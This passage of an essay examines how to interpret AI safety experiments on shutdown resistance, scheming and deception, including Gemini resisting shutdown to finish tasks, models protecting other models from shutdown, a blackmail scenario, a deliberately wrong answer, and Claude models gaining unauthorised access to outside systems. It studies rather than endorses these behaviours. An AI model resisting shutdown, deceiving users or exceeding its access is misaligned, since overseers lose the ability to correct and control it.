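OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. Google DeepMind's team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. They accepted that the models might still have a mild preference for survival, and that resistance might return in a different environment. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Palisade's prompts were also less effective than Google DeepMind's when used in Google DeepMind's environment.

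One reader objected that clear instructions do not show what caused the original behaviour. The model may have reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, then dropped the idea when instructed to. In that case, it had inferred the kind of sub-goal that worries safety researchers. A member of the team replied that the results fit a narrow version of this reasoning, tied to one task and one set of facts. He saw no need to assume a general tendency towards self-preservation acquired in training. The reader answered that the narrow version was the worry, because the same reasoning applies to a great many tasks.

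Treating ranking and inference separately removes much of this disagreement. The instructions gave Gemini two goals, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which came first. If it ranked the problems first, avoiding the shutdown became a means to solving them. Its written reasoning supports this account, because whenever it failed to comply after an advance instruction, it said it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. So the unclear priority could explain why Gemini ranked the problems first, and practical inference could explain why it then tried to avoid the shutdown.

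The last version in the table is the most useful for telling a sub-goal from a final goal. Once the models had submitted their answers, staying switched on no longer helped with the task, and they stopped resisting shutdown. If they had strongly wanted to keep running for its own sake, they should have kept resisting. The test would have been more informative if the researchers had also told the models that shutdown would wipe them, a threat the researchers used only when the instructions already put shutdown first.

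Role-play is harder to rule out. In 33% of non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. It did so in 89% of non-compliant runs with an advance instruction, though there were fewer of these. A model that thought it was solving a puzzle about avoiding shutdown might not have thought it had anything at stake.

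### How to recognise role-play

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows how easily a model can take a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. In one test, the model is told that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a lie, but it also described its upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who was most likely to write prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

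Smith and colleagues also tried telling models to stop role-playing. Gemini almost always dropped the characters it had played in that test and described itself as Gemini. But when a system instruction simply told it that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even when questioned. They think this instruction had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, one prompt can make a model play a character while a similar-looking prompt gives it a false belief.

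In another of their examples, a user asks a question about a virus, says that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The model seems to have been trying to satisfy two conflicting demands, to refuse the request and to answer with a letter, and to have found a response that partly met both. If it had wanted to mislead the user, it would not have revealed that it was trying to disrupt the plan.

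Researchers at the University of California found that models would act to protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), they suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of protecting loved ones and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. The first explanation does not require the model to want the other model to survive, while the second comes close to attributing a final goal. Researchers could compare the two by making the protective act useless and checking whether the model still performs it.

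### Lessons from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare current research on scheming, in which an AI system would covertly pursue goals that its developers did not intend, with research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

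Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario about a threatened model until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. Even with thousands of samples, this doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehaviour. The researchers selected wording that happened to produce misbehaviour when the threat was present, so almost any change to the scenario would probably reduce the rate.

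Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study partly in response to such criticism. They published their research questions in advance, and when they had to adjust scenarios to produce misbehaviour, they tried the changes on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. These precautions address much of the complaint about anecdotes and missing controls, but less of the complaint about the lack of theory. The researchers acknowledge that they gave no explicit account of what the models believed or were trying to bring about.

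Smith and colleagues argue that goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of the three can often work out the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal is interested in food, safety, fighting or mating. If a hungry dog goes to a closed cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so an observer who sees a model hide a message has to guess both what it wanted and what it believed.

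Two other differences make this worse. A model's apparent beliefs change with the prompt much more than an animal's change with its surroundings. There is also less behavior to check. If a person says she doesn't care about seeing a film but runs to catch the bus to the cinema, her running shows that she does care. In an ordinary conversation, a model's only behavior is the text it produces, so there is nothing else to compare that text with.

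Smith and colleagues point out that the last problem is smaller for coding agents and other systems that use tools, because their actions can contradict their words. Researchers also have an advantage over people who study animals. They can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail, and be sure that it remembers nothing of the earlier trials unless they include them in the prompt. But it is difficult to change a model's belief or goal without also turning a real task into a fictional one.

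Even a well-controlled experiment may not show whose goal produced a behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a behaviour is not evidence of a further goal of the model's own if an objective supplied by training, a prompt or the surrounding software already explains it. If a model is instructed to serve American interests and blackmails someone so that it can keep doing so, the instructed goal may be enough to explain the blackmail. The model might really have that goal, but the blackmail would not be evidence that it also wanted to survive.

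Real incidents avoid some of the doubts about invented scenarios. In 2026, Anthropic assessed the motives of its Claude models in four cases where they had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found most of the cases by searching records of cybersecurity tests. To infer a goal from such records, investigators have to establish whether the model thought the system it entered was part of the test.
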